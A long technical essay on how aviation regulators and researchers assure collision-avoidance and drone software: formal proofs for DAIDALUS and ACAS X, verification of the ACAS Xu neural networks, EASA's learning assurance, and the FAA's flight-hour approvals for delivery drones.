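Pilots must see other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them. The pilot of an ordinary aircraft judges by eye what counts as well clear. A drone's remote pilot is not on board to do this, so the drone needs a detect-and-avoid system, and the system's software needs a numerical definition of "well clear".

NASA explains that, under the definition RTCA adopted, two aircraft are well clear while certain distance and time variables stay outside set thresholds. Suppose that aircraft at the same height stop being well clear if they are within 4,000 feet of each other, or if they will reach their closest point in less than 35 seconds and be within 4,000 feet of each other then. Two aircraft on a collision course 12,000 feet apart and closing at 500 feet per second will meet in 24 seconds, so they are no longer well clear. If they were 5,000 feet apart and closing at 50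 feet per second, they would be 100 seconds from meeting and still well clear.

Formal proof affected the choice of definition for "well clear" before anyone wrote the final software. NASA's formal methods group at Langley proposed several mathematical properties that the definition should have. One, local convexity, requires that two aircraft flying straight lose well clear for at most one continuous period. Without it, a warning could start, stop and start again although neither pilot had changed course. An algorithm that looked for only one period of danger could also miss the second.

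The group used the theorem prover PVS to prove that a whole family of definitions had these properties. The government research panel working on the definition treated these properties as necessary conditions, which helped it discard two of the three candidates. Proof was useful here because there was no finished system to test. But it could not determine whether 35 seconds is a safer threshold than 25, which depends on how fast drones turn and how quickly remote pilots react.

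### From the proved algorithm to running code

DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) applies the chosen definition of "well clear". It calculates whether two aircraft are well clear now and, if so, when they will no longer be. It then works out which manoeuvres would keep them apart and how urgent a warning to give. A remote pilot might learn, for example, that any heading between 40 and 75 degrees would bring the drone too close to another aircraft.

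NASA specified these algorithms in PVS and proved that they were functionally correct, meaning that their results match their specification. If the detection algorithm predicts a loss of well clear between 20 and 31 seconds from now, that must be the period implied by the definition of well clear. As with ACAS X, the prediction assumes that the aircraft keep flying as they are. If the other pilot turns after five seconds, the forecast is wrong even though the calculation was correct, and DAIDALUS has to calculate again from the new positions.

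The executable program is written separately, in Java and C++. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues at NASA report that they verified it against the formal models and validated it on difficult encounters that NASA developed with the US Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Both steps are needed because a PVS proof can use exact real numbers, while a Java program rounds them. An encounter just outside a threshold in the model may therefore fall just inside it in the program. Engineers can test for such differences by giving the model and the program the same inputs and comparing the answers, but this doesn't prove that the two always agree.

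Real sensors also give uncertain positions. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, describe a later version of DAIDALUS that accounts for this uncertainty and can change the well-clear thresholds during flight. This version also supports operations near airports, where aircraft routinely fly closer together.

### A reference to compare against

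RTCA published DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid systems, in May 2017. The committee that wrote it included DAIDALUS in an appendix as the reference implementation, a working example that shows developers how to meet the requirements and lets them compare their own results with its results. Wu (2018), at NASA's Ames Research Center, used DAIDALUS as a reference to measure the detect-and-avoid performance of an early version of ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X.

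Manufacturers do not have to use DAIDALUS. The standard sets performance requirements but "does not prescribe a particular algorithm", according to a description on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. NASA labels the published code a prototype. The proof does not help a manufacturer that writes a different algorithm, and one that copies DAIDALUS still has to show that its version works on its own computer.

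The ACAS X standard for airliners, DO-385, is more prescriptive. Its second volume contains required as well as suggested algorithms, and its first describes bench tests for the collision-avoidance logic. These tests can show that a manufacturer has implemented the logic properly. They are less useful for checking whether the logic itself is right, because any fault in a required algorithm would appear in every manufacturer's equipment. That was a good reason to look for faults with a proof before the standard was final. The proof did not find every problem, and in 2019 EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* corrected problems in the requirements and tests that had been discovered during the first implementations.

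### What the FAA recognised

The FAA recognises these standards through technical standard orders. An order sets the minimum performance a type of equipment must meet before the FAA will approve its design and production. Installing the equipment in an aircraft requires a separate approval.

The FAA paid for the ACAS X proof as research, but the requirements that Maggard describes for manufacturers concern performance and software reliability. Wrong or missing collision advice counts as a hazardous failure, so manufacturers must develop the relevant software to Level B of DO-178C. The FAA tolerates a higher failure probability than usual for that level because pilots and air traffic controllers also watch for conflicts. In 2006 two aircraft collided over Brazil after the crew of one failed to notice that its transponder and TCAS were not working. Because of such accidents, the FAA now puts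 more emphasis on failures that give the crew no warning, which a proof about the advice table does not address.

In September 2017, the FAA issued an order adopting DO-365 for detect-and-avoid systems. The order made the standard's performance requirements the basis for approval, but it did not certify DAIDALUS or give manufacturers certification credit for NASA's proofs. Testing remains central. The FAA's draft order *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025), which covers the radar these systems use, requires manufacturers to demonstrate performance under the standard's test conditions. It also calls for software developed to DO-178C with any applicable supplements. One of these supplements is DO-333, so a manufacturer could seek credit for proofs about its own code.

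The standards have since gone through several revisions:

| RTCA standard | Equipment | FAA order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-385 | ACAS X for airliners | TSO-C219 | Effective February 2020 |
| DO-385A (2023) | ACAS X for airliners | TSO-C219a | Supporting circular expected in January 2027 |
| DO-386 (2020) | ACAS Xu for drones | TSO-C211a | FAA planned in December 2025 to reference it |
| DO-365C Change 1 (2025) | Detect-and-avoid systems | TSO-C211a | Effective February 2026 |
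| DO-365D | Detect-and-avoid systems | TSO-C211b | Standard in preparation in December 2025 |

TSO-C211a is the most recent change for drones. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems* reports that it covers operations near airports, and that the head of the drone company Reliable Robotics welcomed it as a framework for certifying the company's equipment. In September 2024 the FAA did not plan to put the next revision, DO-365D, into an order, but by December 2025 it had listed one.

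The proof by Jeannin and colleagues does not cover ACAS Xu. It deals only with climbing and descending, whereas drones may also need to turn to avoid a collision. A later proof covers safe regions for horizontal turns by fixed-wing drones. Some researchers have also tried replacing the ACAS Xu table with neural networks.

Airlines were slow to adopt even the version that Jeannin and colleagues had examined. According to Maggard, no manufacturer had applied for approval under the FAA's first order by September 2023, more than three years after it was issued. US operating rules already allowed ACAS X in place of TCAS, but European rules did not, so manufacturers of equipment for international airliners had little reason to switch.

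## Neural networks on aircraft and the European regulator

The advice table for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, needs more than two gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 small networks could replace the table and use less than three megabytes.

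Replacing the table with a neural network made the advice harder to check. An engineer can look up any entry in a table, but a network calculates its answer from thousands of numbers that nobody chose individually. Researchers have since proved useful facts about networks of this size. EASA, the European regulator, has taken part in research on such proofs and treats them as one possible kind of evidence about machine learning, but neither EASA nor the FAA requires them.

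### Why the usual software evidence does not fit

The flap function in the section on aircraft software contained the number 250, which a reviewer could compare with the requirement. A network trained on examples of correct flap settings might contain hundreds of numerical weights, none of them 250. All the weights together would determine the speed limit, which might be 249.7 knots for one flap setting and 250.4 for another.

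Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls this irrelevant for a network, because neither its weights nor its lines of code represent design choices traceable to a requirement. Structural coverage is also a poor measure for networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a network, where the flap function needed three, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

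Coverage also helped engineers find code that nobody had asked for. Without it, they need another way to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour. Formal proof is attractive because it can relate a network's inputs to its outputs without anyone needing to know what a particular weight does.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system selects one of 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

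Each network has 300 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If an analyst knows which units output zero, the network reduces to simple linear equations. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits.

A toy network with two units shows how a proof works. Its input x lies between 0 and 10. One unit calculates x − 4 and the other calculates 6 − x. Each replaces a negative result with zero, and the network adds the two. The output can be proved never to exceed 7 by checking every combination of units that are on (positive) or off (zero). If both units are on, the output is always 2. If only the first is on, the output is x − 4, which is at most 6. If only the second is on, the output is 6 − x, which is also at most 6. Both units can't be off, because x would have to be at most 4 and at least 6. The limit holds for every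 x in the range, including the infinitely many values that testing would miss.

Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, avoids considering most of these cases. It starts with trial values that satisfy the linear equations but may break the on/off rule at some units. It repairs those units one by one and considers both cases only for units it has to repair repeatedly. After it had done this for about a tenth of the units, the limits it had worked out often settled all the others.

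The researchers checked ten properties, including these six:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
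| If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

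The counterexample to the "weak left" property revealed a real fault, because the network and the table disagreed on that input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network, and the tool would then have to check the network's other properties again.

The 35 failures of the "worst score" property turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The error was therefore in the property, not the networks, and there was no written requirement that could have settled this beforehand.

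How useful a proof is also depends on the exact numbers in the property. The proof about an aircraft directly ahead covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 960 feet per second for both aircraft. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn of 3 degrees per second to help. The proof rules out an absurd answer from the networks in that situation, but it doesn't show that they warn the pilot in time.

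A certifier would also object to Reluplex's use of rounded arithmetic, because DO-333 gives credit only for sound methods. Reluplex rounded for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. They suggested that a later version could produce proofs for a separate program to check.

### From single answers to whole encounters

Proving that advice is consistent does not prove that it prevents collisions. To check whether a network's advice was safe, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues used safe regions, as earlier researchers had for the airliner table (*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, 2019). They approximated the regions with straight lines, which Reluplex can handle, and found thousands of cases in which a network gave unsafe advice. The network imitated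 a notional policy they had generated for the study, so these were not faults in the FAA's own system.

One unsafe advisory may do no harm if the next one corrects it. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore checked whole encounters. They started with a set of possible positions and used verification tools to find every advisory the network could give there. Then they calculated everywhere the aircraft could go next and repeated the process. If none of the resulting sets contains a collision, the network is safe for every encounter that starts from those initial positions.

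Networks giving either horizontal or vertical advice were proved safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed limits. With looser limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe. As with the original ACAS X proofs, the result depends on how the pilots fly. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) later applied the approach to five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, including the logic that switches between them. It guaranteed safety in every proposed scenario, even when the starting positions were uncertain.

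### The network that did not turn away

The ACAS Xu networks were trained to imitate a table, which gave the correct answer for each entry. Boeing used a collision-avoidance network that had no such table and was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties. It received penalties for coming within 2,000 metres of another aircraft and rewards for returning to its route. The network had two layers of 64 units, fewer than half as many units as an ACAS Xu network, and had flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft.

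Researchers from Collins Aerospace and Boeing analysed this network with Marabou, Reluplex's successor. Cofer, one of the researchers, reports that the network always turned away, as expected, when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But it did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The analysis left out cases in which no permitted turn would have kept the aircraft apart, so a better choice was available whenever the network failed to turn away.

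The team also checked six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach, and found unexpected behaviour in five. They attributed this to the training, in which the simulator had seldom produced encounters right at the 2,000-metre boundary. A random test would rarely reach the boundary either, for the same reason. The researchers suggested adding the counterexamples to the training data.

These findings concern the network's decision at a single moment, not whole flights. Collins also demonstrated a run-time monitor that predicted where the network's plan would lead and could switch to a backup planner. One scenario used a deliberately defective network, a direct way to test the switch.

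### Why a robust answer can still be wrong

Many proofs about networks concern local robustness, which researchers can define without writing a requirement for the task. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to x and to every input x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every component i.

Researchers used the verification tool Reluplex to test one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At one of them, changing the inputs by up to 0.05 could alter the network's advice, but Reluplex proved that changing them by up to 0.025 could not. The slowest proof took about four hours.

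This definition of robustness does not require the network's answer to be correct. A network that labels every photograph "no aircraft" is robust for every photograph and every δ. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can check the network's answer at the original point against the table. A person can label a stored photograph from a camera, but nobody labels the pictures that arrive in flight, so the system has no way to check whether a new picture is close to one that the network classified correctly.

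Small numerical changes also poorly describe how pictures change. If a dark aircraft moves three pixels to the left against a bright sky, the pixels along its edges change from almost white to almost black, or the reverse. A proof that allows each pixel to change by 2% doesn't cover the new picture, although a person would see the same aircraft. Rain on the lens or a low sun can change the picture far more.

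The size of the input adds to the difficulty. A network that processes a one-megapixel colour image takes in three million numbers, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network. Cofer describes perception as a strength of machine learning but also the hardest use to verify, because the networks are so large and the requirements so hard to state.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA responded to the missing requirements with learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. The applicant must show with adequate confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The trained network must also perform as required, tolerate disturbances and generalise to inputs that were not in its training data. EASA set out the approach in concept papers in 2021 and 2024, which are guidance for early applicants, not regulations.

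EASA developed the process in two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds automated flight software. The first project, which ended in 2020, used a camera system that guides landings, and the second, which ended in 2021, used one that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is the public account of the second project. It states that nothing in it is binding advice or creates an expectation of approval.

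The projects produced a "W-shaped" process, named for its diagram, which adds a second V to the one engineers use for conventional development. For the aircraft-spotting camera, developers would first decide which distances, weather and backgrounds the system must handle, then collect and label pictures that represent them. They would choose a type of network and a measure of success, train the network, and evaluate it on pictures they had held back. After converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, they would check it again. A separate check would confirm that the data matched the requirements and that developers had used it properly.

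The second check matters for proofs as well as tests, because a theorem proved for a network may no longer hold once engineers round its weights to fit a smaller chip. The Daedalean reports also cover monitors that detect when an input is unlike the training data, because a performance figure means little for such inputs.

Most of this evidence is statistical, so the test images held back from training have to be independent of one another and represent future flights. Thousands of frames from one sunny afternoon would meet neither condition. EASA also asks for quantified generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a network could perform on new data than on its development data.

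Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the manager of EASA's AI programme as saying that the agency would at first accept machine-learning components only below Levels A and B, the two most critical software levels. EASA also limited early uses to supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before deployment. The Boeing network would not qualify, because it used reinforcement learning. The ACAS Xu networks would not qualify either if EASA placed drone collision advice at Level B, where the FAA places the airliner version. The limits would therefore at first exclude some of the networks about which researchers have proved the most.

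An industry proposal by Cofer in 2023 would allow networks even at Level A if they were simple enough, with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs. The developer would use formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data to justify the claim that a network has no unintended behaviour. This would give proof a larger role than EASA's limit does, because proofs work best on small networks, regardless of how critical they are.

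### ForMuLA: proving that a bearing estimate is stable

EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), known as ForMuLA, examined where proofs could fit into learning assurance. Its example was a deep neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing on an aircraft. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance, so an error would not directly affect the aircraft's flight path.

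In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) explain how Collins's engineers analysed the network by turning requirements such as stability and monotonicity into mathematical properties. Stability means that a small change in the sensor readings produces only a small change in the estimate. Monotonicity concerns steady trends in the readings. If signs of wear keep growing, for instance, the estimate should not suggest that the bearing has improved.

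Ideally, an engineer would prove these properties for all possible readings. That was too hard to do efficiently, so the team proved them in small neighbourhoods around points from the test data. They combined two techniques. Abstract interpretation gives a range for the output, but the range may be too wide to show whether a property holds. Simulation-based falsification runs the network on many inputs to look for a violation.

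Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network estimates 200 hours of remaining life, and that this estimate must not shift by more than 10 hours if every reading changes by up to 1%. If abstract interpretation gives a range of 193 to 207 hours, the property is proved. If it gives 185 to 214, the property may still hold, because the true range may be narrower. The engineers then simulate changed readings. A result of 212 hours would disprove the property, but finding no violation would not prove it.

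When every local proof succeeds, most of the input space may still lie outside the neighbourhoods. If the estimator used one reading, 50 neighbourhoods that each spanned 2% of its range could cover the whole range. With 40 independent readings, a neighbourhood that spanned 2% of each range would cover 0.02⁴⁰ of the space, or about one part in 10⁶⁸. Real bearings produce only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so the test points may still be well chosen, but the argument for that is a statistical one about the data. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to measure how well their local properties stand in for the global ones.

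ForMuLA concluded that formal methods could help meet EASA's objectives for a trained network's stability, robustness and compliance with its intended behaviour. Statistical methods supported the checks on data quality. In announcing the report, EASA described some formal approaches as "efficient means of compliance" for objectives in its concept paper. The report recommends no particular tool and calls for more research before the tools can handle networks with many inputs. A network's estimates can be stable but consistently 500 hours too high, so the applicant still has to compare them with real bearings.

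### What MLEAP found

EASA next looked at how an applicant could produce the evidence it requests in its concept papers. MLEAP, a two-year EU-funded project, tried methods on air traffic speech recognition, aircraft damage inspection and ACAS Xu. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, an AI validation company, carried out the project. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) presents the consortium's views, not EASA's.

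The consortium treated robustness as more than resistance to small numerical changes. A picture can change in its pixels, in an object, across the whole scene or in how the situation develops. An inspection network that tolerates slight noise may still miss a dent under unusual lighting. Local robustness proofs mostly address pixel changes, so they can provide only part of the evidence.

The MLEAP consortium also tested ways to measure whether a data set is complete and representative. All of them gave imprecise information that experts had to interpret, and no single method was enough. These limits affect proofs like those in ForMuLA, which start from test points that somebody must first show to be representative. Some measures that researchers use to predict generalisation were negatively correlated with it, so a network with a better score could do worse on new data.

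### Optional in Europe and in the United States

EASA is now turning its guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a non-binding proposal for consultation. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2), but not more autonomous systems. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

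Formal methods have been optional throughout this work. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues listed them, along with run-time monitors and automated test generation, among the techniques that EASA was exploring as acceptable means of compliance. An applicant can support an objective with a proof, tests or other analysis. Meanwhile, EASA can approve individual projects under special conditions based on the concept papers.

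The detailed methods will probably come from a joint standard by SAE, a US engineering body, and EUROCAE, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. In 2023 Cofer outlined a draft under which developers would show the absence of unintended behaviour by examining generalisation, stability and robustness. A proof could help establish these properties, but the outline did not require one. The first edition covers only Levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. It was due in mid-2026, but Kirov's keynote that year, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, still described the standard as under development.

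Under the standard, DO-178C still applies to the ordinary code that runs a trained network, so a developer could still seek credit under DO-333 for proofs about that code. Such proofs would also hold if the network were badly trained, as Adelard pointed out for nuclear robots.

The FAA has worked more project by project. Its 2024 roadmap is a strategy, not a set of certification rules. It recommends starting with less critical uses, keeping existing methods where they work and approving only networks that stop learning before deployment. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to agree on a means of compliance for that project.

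Collins used this process for a network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and its software is at Level D. Collins supplied a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data and process, and test results. The resulting agreement shows that the FAA can accept a neural network without a formal proof, at least where a pilot can ignore poor advice.

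The FAA is less comfortable than EASA with judging a network by how its developers made it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has criticised the draft standard for emphasising the development process over the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input does. A local robustness proof provides evidence about sensitivity, but only around the inputs the analyst chose.

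FAA researchers are also looking beyond these early uses. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) considers machine learning at Level A. It uses Overarching Properties, an approach in which the applicant argues that a system has a few broad properties instead of meeting a long list of objectives. The report is research and does not commit the FAA to approving such a system.

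## Drone approval by flight hours in the United States

The FAA's preference for judging the finished product is strongest for small delivery drones. It has accepted a long series of successful flights in place of much of the design analysis it expects for other aircraft, including most of the evidence about software. The best-known example is the M2, which the California company Matternet built to carry medical supplies. In September 2022, the company announced that the M2 was the first non-military drone to receive a US type certificate (Matternet, 2022).

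### Criteria for one design at a time

Matternet applied for approval of its drone in May 2018. The FAA's proposal in the Federal Register (2020) describes a battery-powered drone of up to 29 pounds, about 50 inches across, that cruises at up to 45 miles per hour and no higher than 400 feet. It would fly over people and out of its pilot's sight, and one pilot might oversee 20 drones.

The FAA's airworthiness standards were written for aircraft with a pilot on board, and many of them required cockpit instruments. Because these standards did not suit the M2 drone, the FAA treated it as a "special class" of aircraft, which allowed the agency to write criteria for that design alone.

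Makers of conventional aircraft usually verify their designs component by component. The FAA decided that, for a drone of the M2's size and complexity, testing the whole aircraft could achieve the same safety objective. It added some design criteria for problems that flight tests might miss. The FAA calls this the durability and reliability process, and its *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes it as the first of its kind in the world. The standards body ASTM International wrote a guide to planning the flights, *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020).

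In November 2020 the FAA proposed similar criteria for ten drones, including Matternet's M2 and Amazon's 89-pound MK27-2. In January 2022 it explained its reasoning for the MK27-2 in *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022), in reply to 27 commenters. In February 2022 it published the final M2 criteria, which were binding on Matternet's application.

### Three requirements for software

The software clause in the proposed M2 criteria required Matternet to test all software that could affect safe operation, control every change to it, and record defects. The clause did not mention tracing requirements to code or measuring structural coverage, both of which DO-178C requires for critical aircraft software.

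Several commenters on Amazon's drone asked the FAA to address how its software was developed. The Air Line Pilots Association asked for some software engineering principles, EASA suggested a structured development process for critical software, and two individuals asked for DO-178C. The FAA made none of these changes. It replied that it did not intend to examine the drone in that much detail, because the flight tests would evaluate it as a whole. The FAA said that for a low-risk aircraft, passing those tests would give enough confidence in the components. A manufacturer could still choose to use DO-178C to qualify its software.

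The pilots' association also wanted the system safety analysis required for airliners, in which engineers work out what each failure could do to the aircraft. The FAA considered this inappropriate for a smaller, simpler machine.

Another commenter asked whether an applicant whose analysis predicted good reliability could fly fewer hours. The FAA offered no reduction, answering that applicants were to demonstrate reliability by accumulating flight hours and that it did not intend to require analysis. A manufacturer that had proved its autopilot correct would therefore have had no reason to expect a shorter trial.

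### No acceptable percentage of failures

Every flight in the trial had to end without a loss of flight, a loss of control, an escape from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. When a commenter asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, the FAA replied that none would be. A parachute landing counts as a failure if it is unplanned and outside the recovery area.

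The trial also had to resemble real service. Under the proposed M2 criteria, Matternet had to fly a representative mix of routes and include the worst combinations of conditions such as weight, wind and temperature. The pilots could not be exceptionally skilled, and the tests had to cover the planned number of drones per pilot. The drones had to undergo the rough handling they would receive in service, with no extra maintenance. Matternet had to report every flight a drone made after entering the trial, including any that went badly.

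In separate tests, applicants cause likely failures on purpose, such as the loss of GPS, the radio link or part of the propulsion system. The drone must stay under control and inside its area.

The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA not to restart the count of flight hours automatically after one failure if the manufacturer had found the cause and validated a repair. The FAA repeated its answer about accumulating hours. A trial with one failure supports the same statistical claim as a failure-free trial if it is about 1.6 times as long, so the hours already flown can still count.

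Restarting can also mislead if the repair does not work. A drone with only a 5% chance of completing the trial has a better-than-even chance of completing at least one of 14 attempts if the repairs between them do not change its reliability. A regulator therefore needs to know about the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

### More people below, more hours in the air

The proposed M2 criteria link the trial to the highest population density the drone would fly over, but they don't set a number of hours. The FAA and the applicant agree on the means of compliance for each project in an issue paper. One commenter on Amazon's criteria asked for more detail about the link, so that all applicants would receive equal treatment.

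A simplified calculation shows why the hours should rise. Suppose that a falling drone hits anyone within an area of four square metres, and that the regulator will tolerate one person hit per 100,000 flight hours. If 1,000 people per square kilometre are outdoors and evenly spread, one crash in 250 hits somebody, so the drone may crash no more than once in 400 hours. By the formula for failure-free trials, the drone would have to fly about 1,200 hours without a crash to show this with 95% confidence. All these figures, including those in the table, are invented.

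| People outdoors per square kilometre | Crashes per person hit | Tolerable crash rate | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 | 1 in 40 hours | about 120 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1 in 400 hours | about 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 in 4,000 hours | about 12,000 |

The FAA later decided that population density was too crude a measure. A delivery route through a city might follow a park where few people walk, while an industrial area with few residents might be crowded during working hours. The final criteria for Amazon's drone refer instead to the operating environment that the applicant describes, and the FAA made the same change in *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Flirtey F4.5. The required flight hours still depended on where the drone would operate. In the FAA's example, a drone doing agricultural work in the countryside would need fewer hours than the same drone delivering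 packages in a city.

### What the hours can support

Matternet said in its announcement that the FAA's evaluation "proves the safety and reliability" of the M2. A trial without failures supports only an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit may be much less reassuring when a whole fleet is flying.

O'Connor reports in *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate* that the M2 can fly up to 12.5 miles. A flight of that length takes about 17 minutes at the drone's top cruising speed, so the 1,200-hour trial in the table equals about 4,300 such flights. Twenty drones that each fly four hours a day would complete the trial in 15 days.

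In commercial service, the same 20 drones would fly 29,200 hours a year, matching the total hours of the trial every 15 days. If they crashed at the highest rate the trial could not rule out, one in 400 hours, there would be 73 crashes a year. With 1,000 people outdoors per square kilometre, a falling drone would hit somebody about once every three and a half years. A hundred such fleets would hit about 29 people a year.

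The true crash rate may be far lower, but a trial of this length can't show that. A drone that crashed once every 1,700 hours on average would still have a 50% chance of passing. One crash-free year of service across the fleet would provide stronger evidence than the trial, supporting a rate of about one crash in 10,000 hours, but people on the ground would be exposed to the risk in the meantime.

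A regulator might accept flight hours as evidence for a delivery drone but not for an airliner because the drone has nobody on board and most crashes would hit nobody. The target for an airliner is around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Hours flown in parallel can also miss faults that appear only after a long continuous run. Suppose the program in the pilot's control station counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number and stops sending commands when the count returns to zero, after about 50 days. Twenty drones would finish the trial in 15 days without triggering the fault. In service, one control station left running could lose contact with all 20 drones at once. Each drone should then carry out a pre-set action, such as landing, but the 20 losses would not be independent events. Trying to prove that the program works for any running time would expose the fault without running the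 program for 50 days.

Approval by flight hours also complicates software updates. EASA pointed out that a trial with many flight hours would limit later changes to the drone. The FAA replied in 2022 that the normal rules for design changes applied, and that it was still developing procedures for drones approved this way.

### A simple monitor around a complex autopilot

Flight hours are especially weak evidence about equipment that rarely operates. EASA asked whether the trial would cover emergency recovery systems, which a successful flight never uses. The FAA answered that the trial would show only that such equipment did not prevent normal flight. If a safety function is needed once in 1,000 hours, a 1,200-hour trial might test it once or not at all.

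Run-time assurance depends on this sort of function. ASTM describes the approach for aircraft in a separate standard, F3269. Like the governor proposed for nuclear robots, a run-time monitor limits a component that is too complex to verify fully, such as an autopilot containing a neural network. If the aircraft is about to leave safe conditions, a switch gives control to a simpler recovery function, which might fly the drone home or land it. Safety then depends on the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the sensor data they use, so the developer has to show that these are trustworthy.

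The proof can be short, as in the case of a battery monitor. Suppose a drone flies at up to 20 metres per second, with its remaining charge measured in seconds of flight. Once a second, the monitor lets the autopilot continue only if the charge exceeds the time needed to fly home by at least two seconds. During the next second, the autopilot uses one second of charge and takes the drone at most 20 metres farther away, which adds at most one second to the journey home. The margin shrinks by at most two seconds, so the drone can still get home at the next check. If the margin is then below two seconds, the recovery function takes over.

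The same argument applies to every second of the flight, so the drone never flies too far to return, whatever the autopilot does. An engineer has to verify one comparison between measured quantities instead of a network with millions of weights. The proof still holds after an autopilot update, provided the drone's top speed and power consumption stay within the assumed limits.

The drone's six-kilometre journey home takes 300 seconds in still air. In a headwind of five metres per second, it flies home at only 15 metres per second and takes 400 seconds. The drone could run out of charge on the way unless the monitor calculates the journey time for the strongest permitted headwind.

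The proposed M2 criteria do not require a monitor of this kind or mention formal verification. Applicants may request approval for geofencing, which keeps a drone inside a set area, but they must show through testing that it works in all operating conditions. The same applies to detect-and-avoid equipment. A developer could use a proof to find faults beforehand but would still have to carry out the tests.

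### Part 108: a declaration instead of a certificate

The FAA was still writing criteria for individual designs in 2024, when its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Wing's Hummingbird took effect. Later that year, in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress ordered the FAA to write a general rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA published its proposal, known as Part 108, in August 2025 as *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025). The proposal covers uses such as package delivery, farming and aerial surveying.

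Under the proposal, manufacturers would submit a declaration of compliance instead of obtaining a type certificate, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The declaration would be based on FAA-accepted industry standards for design, production and testing. Operators of higher-risk flights, such as those involving larger fleets or denser populations, would need an operating certificate and face more FAA oversight.

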